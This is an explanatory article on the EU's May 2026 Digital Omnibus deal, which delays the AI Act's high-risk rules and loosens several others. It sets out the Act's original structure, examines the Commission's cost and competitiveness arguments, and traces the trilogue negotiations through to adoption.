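# The EU's May 2026 deal to delay and loosen the AI Act (the Digital Omnibus on AI)

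## What the AI Act required before it was changed

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. On 7 May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council of the EU provisionally agreed to postpone most of its rules for "high-risk" AI, loosen several others, and ban AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Official Journal of the European Union published the agreement on 24 July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July. Its short title is the Digital Omnibus on AI, or the Omnibus. An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once.

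Three institutions make EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and oversees how member states apply them. The European Parliament, directly elected by citizens, and the Council, made up of national ministers, can each amend a proposal, which becomes law only when both adopt the same text. They usually negotiate that text in trilogues, closed meetings between representatives of all three institutions. The May deal came after nine hours of talks in the third trilogue on the Omnibus, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*.

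The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it entered into force as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 on 1 August 2024, less than two years before the deal to change it. An EU regulation binds people and companies directly, without needing national laws to implement it. This made the Act unusual at the time, when most regulators elsewhere had issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, as the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha notes in her *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*.

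### Who the Act binds, and how it sorts AI

The 2024 text of the *EU AI Act*, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, places most duties on either providers or deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. If a Californian company sells CV-screening software to a Spanish hospital, the company is the provider, even if it has no office in Europe, and the hospital is the deployer.

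Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose. For example, a hospital could take on these duties by using a general office chatbot to rank job applicants.

The Act's exemptions include systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, systems built solely for scientific research, and purely personal use.

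For everything else, the Act ties its rules to risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels.

At the top are practices that the Act prohibits outright. The original list had eight:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability to similar effect
- social scoring
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone
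- scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places, with narrow exceptions

The next level is high-risk systems, which the Act permits only if they meet strict requirements. Most of the argument over the Omnibus concerns this level. Systems at the level below are subject only to the transparency duties in Article 50. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of generative systems must put a machine-readable signal into the output (marking), and deployers who publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial (labelling). These duties can also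 apply to high-risk systems. The remaining systems, the large majority, face almost no obligations, though the original Article 4 required every provider and deployer to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it.

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from these risk tiers. Such models, including the large language models behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations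 (individual arithmetic steps). Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models against attack.

Both sets of rules can apply to a single product. If the Californian company built its CV screener on another firm's language model, that firm would be responsible for the model and the Californian company for the screener.

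### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 makes a system high-risk in either of two ways.

One route to high-risk status is based on product safety law. Under Article 6(1), an AI system that is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, is high-risk only if the relevant law requires a third-party conformity assessment before sale. The Commission's example is AI used in robot-assisted surgery. The 2024 text defined a safety component as a part that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The Omnibus has since narrowed this definition.

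Annex I lists product laws in two sections. Section A originally listed twelve, covering machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment, medical devices and other goods. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to these products, alongside the product law. Section B lists eight more laws, mainly on cars, tractors, trains, ships and aviation. Almost none of the Act applies directly to these products, but Articles 102 to 109 amend the sectoral laws so that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes future technical rules under them. A carmaker therefore has no high-risk duties under the AI Act itself, and would face equivalent ones only once they were added to the rules for approving vehicles.

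A system can also be high-risk because of its intended use. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, and under Article 6(2) a system intended for one of these uses is high-risk whether or not it is part of a physical product. CV-screening software is a standard example.

| Annex III area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; recognising emotions |
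| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or in water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
| Education and vocational training | Deciding admissions; marking work; detecting cheating in tests |
| Employment | Filtering job applications; deciding promotions and dismissals; monitoring performance |
| Essential services | Assessing eligibility for benefits; credit scoring; pricing life and health insurance; triaging emergency calls |
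| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence; assessing the risk of reoffending |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Examining asylum and visa applications; assessing the risk a traveller poses |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping judges research and apply the law; influencing how people vote |

The list covers particular uses, not whole sectors. For example, it includes credit scoring but not financial fraud detection, and remote face recognition but not checks that someone is who they claim to be, such as when unlocking a phone.

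Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four limited things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Software that only files job applications by vacancy would plausibly qualify for this exemption. The exemption never covers software that profiles applicants, meaning that it processes personal data to evaluate them as individuals. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, but must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

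### What a high-risk system has to do

Articles 8 to 15 contain the core requirements. The provider has to meet them before the system goes on sale and keep meeting them afterwards.

Under Article 9, on risk management, the company must first identify the CV screener's foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and repeat this process throughout the system's life. Under Article 10, the records used to train and test the screener must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people it will assess and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The company must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and correct them.

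Article 11 requires technical documentation detailed enough for an authority to check compliance. The provider must keep it for ten years after the system reaches the market. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, so that someone can later reconstruct what happened. Article 13 requires the provider to give the hospital instructions that cover what the screener is for, how accurate it is and when it may go wrong.

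Article 14 requires human oversight, which means the people in charge of the system must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against attackers who tamper with the training data or craft inputs to fool the system.

Deployers have fewer duties, mostly set out in Article 26. The hospital must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the screener, monitor how the screener works, keep the logs under the hospital's control for at least six months, and tell its workers and the applicants that it is using the system. Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of credit-scoring or life and health insurance systems must in most cases also assess the system's effect on fundamental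 rights before first using it.

### Standards and conformity assessment

The requirements in Articles 8 to 15 are deliberately broad because they have to fit both a surgical robot and an exam-marking tool. They set no numerical thresholds, so a provider could read all eight articles and still not know whether its training data is "sufficiently representative" or whether 90% accuracy is enough.

In EU product law, harmonised standards are supposed to fill that gap. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to turn legal requirements into technical specifications, then cites the finished standards in the Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. Following the standards is voluntary, but a provider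 that doesn't use them must describe in detail how it meets each requirement by other means, which is harder and legally riskier, especially for a small company. The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if suitable standards fail to appear.

Before sale, someone has to check the system against the requirements. This is the conformity assessment, and who performs it depends on the type of system:

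- For Annex III systems outside biometrics, the provider checks itself. It verifies its own quality management system, documentation and development process, and no outsider takes part.
- For biometric systems, the provider can choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out these assessments.
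- For products in Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in the product law, and the AI requirements become part of that check. A notified body that already examines a surgical robot as a medical device would examine its AI as well.

A notified body can demand further tests or run its own, examine the training data and, as a last resort, get access to the trained model. Once the system has passed, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking, which is also used on toys and electrical goods. A system that is substantially modified must be assessed again.

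The Act does not require independent experts to vet every high-risk system. The CV screener, for example, can go into use without an outside review. The main external check comes later, from the national market surveillance authority that enforces the Act.

### The original calendar and the fines

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* originally set out four steps for applying the Act.

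| Date | Rules due to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; national authorities and penalty rules |
| 2 August 2026 | Annex III high-risk rules, transparency duties and most of the rest |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk rules for AI in Annex I products |

The first two steps took effect on time. The Omnibus then entered into force six days before the third was due and moved the high-risk dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service has since updated.

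Under the original Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market by August 2026 would come under the Act only if its design changed significantly afterwards. The exception was systems intended for public authorities, which had until August 2030 to comply. The start date therefore determined how many existing systems could stay in use without meeting the new requirements.

Fines come in three tiers, each capped at a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A prohibited practice can cost up to €35 million or 7%. Breaches of most other duties, including those on high-risk systems and transparency, can cost up to €15 million or 3%. Giving authorities false or misleading information can cost up to €7.5 million or 1%. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the caps are €140 million, €60 million and €20 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the cap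 is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million would face at most €700,000, even for a prohibited practice.

National authorities or courts impose these fines. The Commission can itself fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover under *Article 101*. Its AI Office supervises those models, and the Omnibus has extended that supervision to many systems built on them.

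## Why the Commission reopened the law so soon

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, less than sixteen months after the AI Act entered into force and more than eight months before the rules for Annex III systems were due to apply. It had planned to evaluate the Act in 2029. Nobody had yet had to follow the high-risk rules, so the Commission could not cite experience with them. It argued that Europe is falling behind in technology partly because of regulation, that complying with the Act costs too much, and that the high-risk rules could not sensibly start on time. Technology firms and the US government also pressed for changes.

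### The package of November 2025

The proposal was part of a wider programme to simplify EU rules. In a February 2025 communication, *A Simpler and Faster Europe*, the Commission set out to cut administrative burdens by at least 25% for all companies and 35% for small and medium-sized ones before its term ends in 2029. It has pursued this mainly through omnibus packages, beginning with one on sustainability reporting. The digital package was the seventh, so EU documents often call it Omnibus VII. In October 2025 the European Council, where national leaders meet, asked the Commission for more simplification packages, including one on digital rules.

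The November package contained two proposed laws with confusingly similar names. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) amended the AI Act and a small part of EU aviation law, and it is the one that became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Its main measures would have:

- tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, with a final cut-off date
- replaced companies' duty to train staff in AI with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage such training
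- extended some of the Act's relief for small firms to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the official definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise
- moved supervision of many systems built on general-purpose models to the AI Office
- given generative systems already on the market until February 2027 to mark their output

The proposal contained neither the ban on nudification apps nor the special treatment of machinery. Parliament and the Council added both later.

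The companion proposal, called simply the Digital Omnibus, covers data, privacy and cybersecurity. It would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, change the rules on cookies, merge several laws on data sharing, and let companies report a cyber incident once instead of to several authorities. It also covers the use of personal data to develop and run AI systems. Unlike the AI proposal, it had no August deadline, and it moved more slowly. In spring 2026, when negotiators were already working on the AI proposal, talks on the companion had not begun, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*.

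Alongside the two laws, the Commission proposed digital "business wallets" for companies' dealings with authorities, published a data strategy, and opened a broader review of its digital laws. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) put the savings from the package at up to €5 billion by 2029, plus €150 billion a year from the wallets. The Commission estimated that the changes to the AI Act would save €297 million to €433 million a year. Some coverage overstated their share. The subheading of Bonini's *EU simplification efforts now reach the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), for example, attributed the €5 billion to them.

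The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the study that normally accompanies a major proposal and compares alternatives. It said the amendments were "technical in nature" and left no options worth comparing. That is hard to accept for the delay, because the Commission could have considered alternatives such as a shorter postponement or writing common specifications itself.

### Whether regulation is holding Europe back

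Much of the economic argument comes from a report on the EU's competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had asked him to write it, and the Commission published it on 9 September 2024, less than six weeks after the AI Act entered into force.

*The future of European competitiveness* (Draghi, 2024) found that the gap between EU and US economic output, measured in constant prices, widened from just over 15% in 2002 to 30% in 2023. Lower EU productivity accounted for most of the difference in output per person, and technology explained much of the productivity gap. Excluding the main information technology sectors, European productivity grew about as fast as American productivity between 2000 and 2019. US companies attracted 61% of global funding for AI start-ups, and EU companies 6%.

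Draghi named regulation as one cause. He counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. Complying with so many rules is largely a fixed cost, which large companies can spread over more revenue. Since the largest technology companies are often American, he argued, heavy regulation can protect them from young European rivals. He also criticised unclear overlaps between the AI Act and the GDPR (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025).

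Draghi's main example from the AI Act, however, was the computing threshold above which general-purpose models face extra duties, which the Commission did not propose to change. He turned to the high-risk rules a year later, two months before the Commission made its proposal. In *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, Draghi (2025) said that the Act's first bans had caused no major complications but that the high-risk stage should be "paused until we better understand the drawbacks". He wanted authorities to judge models by their real capabilities and demonstrated risks once they were on sale, which would require a different kind of law from one that sets conditions before sale.

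There is some evidence that digital regulation has drawbacks. In the same speech, Draghi cited research that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for EU firms by about 20% relative to US firms. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank that wants the EU to repeal the AI Act and start again, gives two examples in *Draghi's Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024): Scale AI, an American data company, chose London over the EU for its headquarters, and Meta withheld its then-latest model from the EU, citing regulatory concerns.

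None of this is strong evidence about the high-risk rules in particular. The 20% figure concerns a privacy law that has applied since 2018. Meta's decision was about a general-purpose model, which the Act regulates separately. The productivity gap had been widening for two decades before the AI Act existed. Companies react to rules before they apply, so the Act may already have discouraged some investment, but two anecdotes aren't enough to estimate how much.

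Draghi also listed many causes besides regulation. European companies spend about half as much on research and innovation as American ones, relative to the size of the economy, and concentrate it in older industries such as cars. Young firms struggle to expand across 27 partly separate national markets, and the EU raises 5% of the world's venture capital funds, compared with 52% in the US. In 2025 he added that industrial electricity, which data centres depend on, costs more than twice as much in Europe as in the US. Bruegel (2024), a Brussels think tank, likewise treated high compliance costs as one of several factors.

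Slow adoption is another part of the problem. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Competitiveness the European Way* (2026) stresses that AI's economic effects come mainly from its spread through ordinary firms, where Europe is slow, and less from frontier breakthroughs. The Act could slow that spread further, since a hospital unsure of its duties may decide not to buy a CV screener. But it could also help, because buyers may trust a system more if it has to meet a common standard, and a single EU law spares its provider from dealing with 27 national ones.

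Europe does lag, and digital regulation as a whole probably contributes to it. The evidence that the AI Act's high-risk rules are a significant cause is much weaker.

### What compliance costs, and what the Omnibus saves

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied both proposals, contains the Commission's figures. Its staff admitted that they had "no reliable calculations" of what the Act costs businesses, because most of the law did not yet apply, so they used the impact assessment from 2021, when the Act was still a proposal.

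That assessment put the cost for a provider of a high-risk system at a theoretical maximum of about €10,000, assuming the provider already followed standard business procedures. Some providers would pay another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Only 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, and the total for all providers would be at most €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. Even the upper figure is less than 0.1% of the €791 billion of value added that the EU's information and communications technology sector produced in 2022, though the burden would be far greater for a small start-up with one high-risk product than for the sector as a whole.

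These numbers may well be too low, because the original assessment did not cover the duties that Parliament and the Council added after 2021. But the Commission based most of its savings estimate on these numbers.

| Proposed change | How the Commission calculated the saving | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ending companies' AI literacy duty | 222,750 companies using AI × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
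| Delaying high-risk rules until standards are ready | 34% of €200–600 million in compliance and verification costs | €68–204 million |
| Moving supervision to the AI Office | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| Lighter documentation for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| Ending registration of exempted systems | 1,485 companies × €100 | €0.15 million |

Between half and three quarters of the total comes from AI literacy, which is not specific to high-risk systems. The €1,000 is a rough guess. In a Commission survey, about 36% of respondents put their extra yearly cost at up to €10,000. The staff chose a much lower average because large companies were overrepresented and many firms would train their employees anyway.

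Parliament and the Council then kept a softer version of the duty. The final text in the Official Journal of the European Union still requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, so companies will save only part of the €222.75 million. If they saved none of it, the estimated savings would fall to between €74 million and €210 million a year, nearly all from the delay.

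The estimated saving from the delay is based on the same survey, which went to companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early. It drew 44 responses, and participants could choose which sections to answer. Asked how much more compliance would cost without standards, 20% expected an increase of at least 80%, about 13% expected 50% to 80%, and about 27% expected 20% to 50%. The rest gave no figure. These percentages imply that only 15 or 30 companies answered the question. The Commission's 34% matches the average if the top group is counted as exactly 80%, the other two ranges are counted at their midpoints, and everyone who gave no figure is assumed to expect no increase.

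Counting the missing answers as zero lowers the result, so the Commission was not simply inflating its estimate. The same method gives about 57% when applied only to those who gave a figure. But the group is very small and self-selected, which makes it a weak basis for a saving of up to €204 million. For the company that makes the CV screener, a 34% increase would raise a €10,000 bill to €13,400.

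The Commission also listed this saving as recurring, although a postponement can save companies the cost of not having standards only until the standards exist.

The estimate for small mid-caps contains a smaller error. The staff started from 38,000 such companies and assumed that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that 10% of the developers make high-risk systems. Those assumptions give about 520 companies and a saving of about €1 million. The published figure is 1,250 companies, apparently because the staff left out the 41%. The amount of money is small, but an outside review might have caught the error.

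The Commission's evidence from companies is more persuasive than its arithmetic. In a panel of small and medium-sized firms, 30% named uncertainty about the Act's scope and applicable rules as a difficulty, and 18% named access to standards and guidance. Only 8% mentioned bureaucratic hurdles or duplicated procedures. Across all groups, respondents to the Commission's call for evidence wanted targeted changes, not a major overhaul. Their main complaint was that they did not know what the Act required, which the Commission can partly fix without making the requirements lighter. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung similarly argues, in *How the AI Act can be simplified without losing its protective effect*, that simplification should mean clearer and more coherent rules, and that people often wrongly equate it with deregulation.

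### The standards that arrived late

The argument about timing is the easiest to check. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write the standards for high-risk AI. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025. In June, the Commission updated its request to match the Act's final text and extended the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed.

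This schedule caused some of the delay. The Commission made its request more than a year before the Act was final, so the drafters started from requirements that could still change. After the final text appeared, the Commission took almost a year to update the request, which left about two months for the remaining work.

By early 2026 only one of the main draft standards was far along. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the draft on quality management completed its public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment, in January. The drafts on risk management, cybersecurity, data quality, bias, accuracy and robustness, and on logging, transparency and human oversight, had not reached that stage. CEN and CENELEC had adopted emergency measures, such as publishing six of the most delayed standards directly after a positive enquiry vote, and aimed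 to finish in the last quarter of 2026.

The European Parliament's research service reports that the first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026 and that the rest were still in development that month. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, including who is responsible for what and how the company controls changes to its products. The CV screener's provider can use this standard to set up its internal procedures, but it still has no finished standard for testing the screener for bias or judging when its training data is representative enough.

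Many member states also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would enforce the Act and to adopt rules on penalties. These delays can hold up companies directly, because a country without a notifying authority cannot designate the notified bodies that some products need.

If the rules for Annex III systems had applied on 2 August 2026, none of the harmonised standards would have been ready. Whether the rules would have been impossible to apply without them depends on the system. The CV screener's provider could still have assessed its own product, at greater cost and with less certainty that an authority would agree. A provider of face-recognition software would have had more difficulty, because without standards it would have needed a notified body, and there might have been few to choose from.

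Parliament and the Council relied mainly on this argument. Recital 2 of the final regulation, which sets out their reasons, attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to delays in the standards and national frameworks. It does not claim that the high-risk requirements themselves were too strict.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to loosen

Late standards justify delaying the duties until companies have had time to use the standards, but they don't justify weakening the duties permanently. A requirement to test a CV screener for bias is just as reasonable once a standard explains how to do it. The cost argument could support either a delay or a weaker duty, depending on where the cost comes from. If most of it comes from uncertainty, standards and guidance should reduce it. If the duty itself is wasteful, as the Commission believed the AI literacy duty was, it should be changed.

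The competitiveness argument mostly supports lighter duties rather than a delay. A company that cannot afford to comply with the high-risk rules in 2026 will probably still be unable to in December 2027. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes roughly this complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real, and argues that Brussels only bought itself time. Draghi's case for a pause has a related weakness. The drawbacks of rules are hard to learn when nobody has to follow them, although voluntary early adopters and supervised testing can provide some evidence.

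Other critics of the delay wanted the rules to apply. Consumer groups and other NGOs, some standards bodies and some citizens told the Commission that slowing down would discourage companies from investing in compliance. A firm that spent money preparing for August 2026 now competes with rivals that benefited from waiting. Governments and standards bodies also learn that the EU may move a deadline if they miss it.

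The objection is fair, but companies did not control when the standards would be ready, and one that prepared early might have had to redo its work once they were. Enforcing the original date would mostly have punished providers for delays they did not cause.

The delay also has a downside for the public, which the savings table omits. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission said it did not expect the proposal to change the Act's effect on fundamental rights. Its staff were more candid in the working document, accepting that postponement could delay the Act's benefits for those rights and judging this proportionate. They did not estimate how many job applicants or borrowers an untested system might treat unfairly in the meantime.

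The extra time may still not be enough. The standards were originally due in April 2025, about fifteen months before the Annex III rules were to apply. If CEN and CENELEC finish the remaining standards at the end of 2026, as they intend, companies will have about eleven months before the new date of 2 December 2027. The Commission must also cite each standard in the Official Journal, and any time that takes will shorten this period.

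## How the deal was negotiated and became law

The Omnibus passed quickly by EU standards. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, just over seven months after the Commission's proposal. The AI Act took 37 months to reach the same point, based on dates in the Council of the EU's *Timeline* (2026).

Parliament and the Council agreed on the new dates for high-risk AI early on, but they nearly failed to agree on whether the Act's high-risk rules should keep applying directly to AI in machines, toys, medical devices and other regulated products.

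### Why 2 August 2026 was a hard deadline

Under Article 113 of the AI Act, the rules for Annex III systems would start to apply on 2 August 2026 unless another regulation changed the date first. The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026) pointed out at the end of April that, for the date to change, a deal between negotiators, a vote in Parliament, the Council's approval and publication in the Official Journal all had to happen within about three months.

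If the institutions had missed the date, providers of new Annex III systems would have had to meet the full high-risk requirements without finished standards and, in many countries, without a working authority. A company launching a new CV screener on 3 August would have needed a completed conformity assessment, technical documentation and a CE marking. Article 111 would have exempted a screener already on sale from these duties until the company significantly changed the design.

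Under the original law, the high-risk rules for AI in Annex I products did not apply until August 2027, although some press reports implied that all the high-risk rules were about to start. Without the deal, providers of generative systems already on the market would have had to mark their output from 2 August 2026, and the Act would not have banned nudification apps.

Parliament and the Council could still have passed the delay in the autumn, but the original rules would have applied in the meantime. After the talks failed in April, Oliver Belitz of the law firm Bird & Bird advised companies to plan for 2 August and treat any postponement as a bonus (Conventus Law, 2026). He wrote that companies that had paused their preparations in late 2025 had to restart immediately.

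### What each side wanted

The member states' ambassadors endorsed the Council's negotiating position on 13 March 2026. Cyprus, which held the Council's rotating presidency until the end of June, negotiated for the member states. Marilena Raouna, its deputy minister for European affairs, spoke publicly for the presidency on the proposal. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, led the Commission's delegation at the May session.

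In Parliament, the committees for the internal market and for civil liberties shared the file, so each had a lead negotiator, known as a co-rapporteur. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), represented the internal market committee, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew Europe group, represented the civil liberties committee. The committees backed a joint position by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026). The full Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, and the first trilogue took place the same day.

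The two positions had a lot in common. Parliament and the Council both turned the Commission's cut-off dates for the high-risk rules into fixed start dates. Both added a ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent, after users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok generated such images on a huge scale. Both wanted to let companies process sensitive personal data to correct bias, but only where strictly necessary.

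| Issue | Commission, November 2025 | Council, 13 March | Parliament, 26 March | Deal, 7 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of Annex III rules | When standards are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Start of Annex I rules | When standards are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking by generative systems already on the market | 2 February 2027 | 2 February 2027 | 2 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
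| Ban on nudification apps | Not proposed | Included | Included | Included |
| Product laws in Section A of Annex I | All twelve stay | All twelve stay | All twelve move to Section B | Machinery moves, eleven stay |

Negotiators disagreed over Parliament's proposal to move every product law from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which would have left the Commission to write AI requirements into each law. Supporters argued that manufacturers already follow strict safety rules and that a second set would duplicate work and costs.

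One weakness of this plan, according to Caroli's (2026) *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, was that Parliament had set no date for the new requirements. Until the Commission wrote them, a manufacturer of AI-assisted surgical robots would have had no specific AI rules to follow beyond any already in medical device law. Matheson's *EU legislators reach agreement on AI Digital Omnibus Regulation* reports that the Council also thought the product laws did not adequately address risks particular to AI.

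McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, accepted that overlapping rules were a problem but warned that moving AI requirements into product laws could prove "deregulatory rather than simplifying", Casovan reported in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European standards work on AI, hoped that the high-risk part of the Act would keep its structure, since changing it would undo some of the groundwork for standards that were already late.

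### Twelve hours without a deal

The second trilogue, the last one scheduled, began on 28 April. It broke down after about twelve hours, at around 2 a.m. the next day, over the move from Section A to Section B. Bracy's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that the two sides had agreed on the new high-risk dates before the session started. But trilogues work on the principle that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, so the negotiators could not adopt the dates separately.

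Kokalari blamed the Council and said it needed to show it was "serious about cutting bureaucracy". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who followed the proposal for her group, blamed the EPP and accused its German members of staging a "coup" with the far right.

Germany played a large part in the dispute. Chancellor Friedrich Merz, whose party belongs to the EPP, had told German chief executives in April that he wanted to free industrial AI from a regulatory "straightjacket" where possible, according to Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. The German manufacturer Siemens called for an end to "double regulation". DigitalEurope, a technology trade association, said that getting the law right would avoid up to €31 billion in unnecessary compliance costs. The Commission had estimated that high-risk compliance and verification would cost at most about €600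 million a year across the EU. DigitalEurope's figure is more than fifty times larger, though the two may not cover the same period or costs.

Most governments were not persuaded at first. Agence Europe's *‘AI omnibus’* lists Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary as opponents of Parliament's plan. "We do not want to go back on the AI Act," said Óscar López, Spain's digital minister. These seven countries have a little over a fifth of the EU's population, too little to block a Council decision. Such a decision normally needs the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population, so the large countries that had not taken a side mattered a great deal.

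### What each side gave up in May

On 30 April, the day after the talks broke down, Markus Richter, a state secretary in Germany's digital ministry, proposed a compromise at an informal meeting of ministers in Cyprus. He recommended moving industrial regulation out of Section A and leaving the other product laws there. This was much less than Parliament had asked for, but close to what the negotiators eventually accepted.

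Caroli writes that Merz lobbied other governments and the Commission directly, that France and Italy came to support Germany's position, and that the Commission, at first firmly opposed, began to soften. She is not a neutral observer, because she worked on the original Act as an adviser to Brando Benifei, a centre-left MEP who opposed moving all the product laws. But her account is consistent with the narrower request Richter had made publicly.

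The third trilogue, called at short notice, began on 6 May and ended nine hours later, at about 4:30 a.m. on 7 May. The Council agreed to move machinery to Section B, provided the Commission adds equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules. Parliament gave up on moving the other eleven laws. Kokalari expressed disappointment, telling Agence Europe that "the Council has only accepted the machinery regulation".

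Parliament got smaller concessions for the products that stayed in Section A. The Commission can waive individual AI Act duties where a product law already gives equivalent protection, and it must publish guidance on following both sets of rules. The negotiators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer AI features in products count as high-risk. Officials had discussed versions of all these ideas in the weeks before the session.

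The two sides set the marking deadline at 2 December 2026, closer to Parliament's date than to the Council's. The Council described this as cutting the grace period from six months to three, but August to December is four months, and recital 38 of the regulation also gives four. The Council wanted to give member states until December 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under an authority's supervision, but accepted August 2027. Without any obvious public concession, it also restored a duty the Commission had proposed to abolish. Providers who decide that their Annex III system is exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it.

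According to Caroli, the deal also involved another trade, inside Parliament. Left-wing groups concentrated on winning the nudification ban and let the right pursue an exemption for industrial AI, expecting the Council and the Commission to stop it later. That plan nearly failed when the Commission and some governments shifted towards the exemption. If she is right, the left may have conceded more than it needed to, because the Council had included a ban in its own position before Parliament's committees voted on theirs.

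### From provisional agreement to law

On 13 May the ambassadors approved the provisional agreement. Germany had hoped for more but planned to support it, according to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026). The ambassadors also authorised a letter promising that the Council would accept Parliament's position if Parliament adopted the agreed text. This allowed the law to pass at first reading, without a second round of amendments and votes that might have run past August.

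Parliament's two committees approved the agreement on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light*, 2026). The full Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

Support had fallen to 65% of those taking part, from 89% in March, almost entirely because of abstentions. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the conservative ECR group had announced it would abstain because the text did too little to simplify the rules. Renew Europe and two groups to the right of the ECR also thought the simplification fell short. The Greens and The Left, by contrast, saw no need to reopen the Act and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", although they welcomed the nudification ban.

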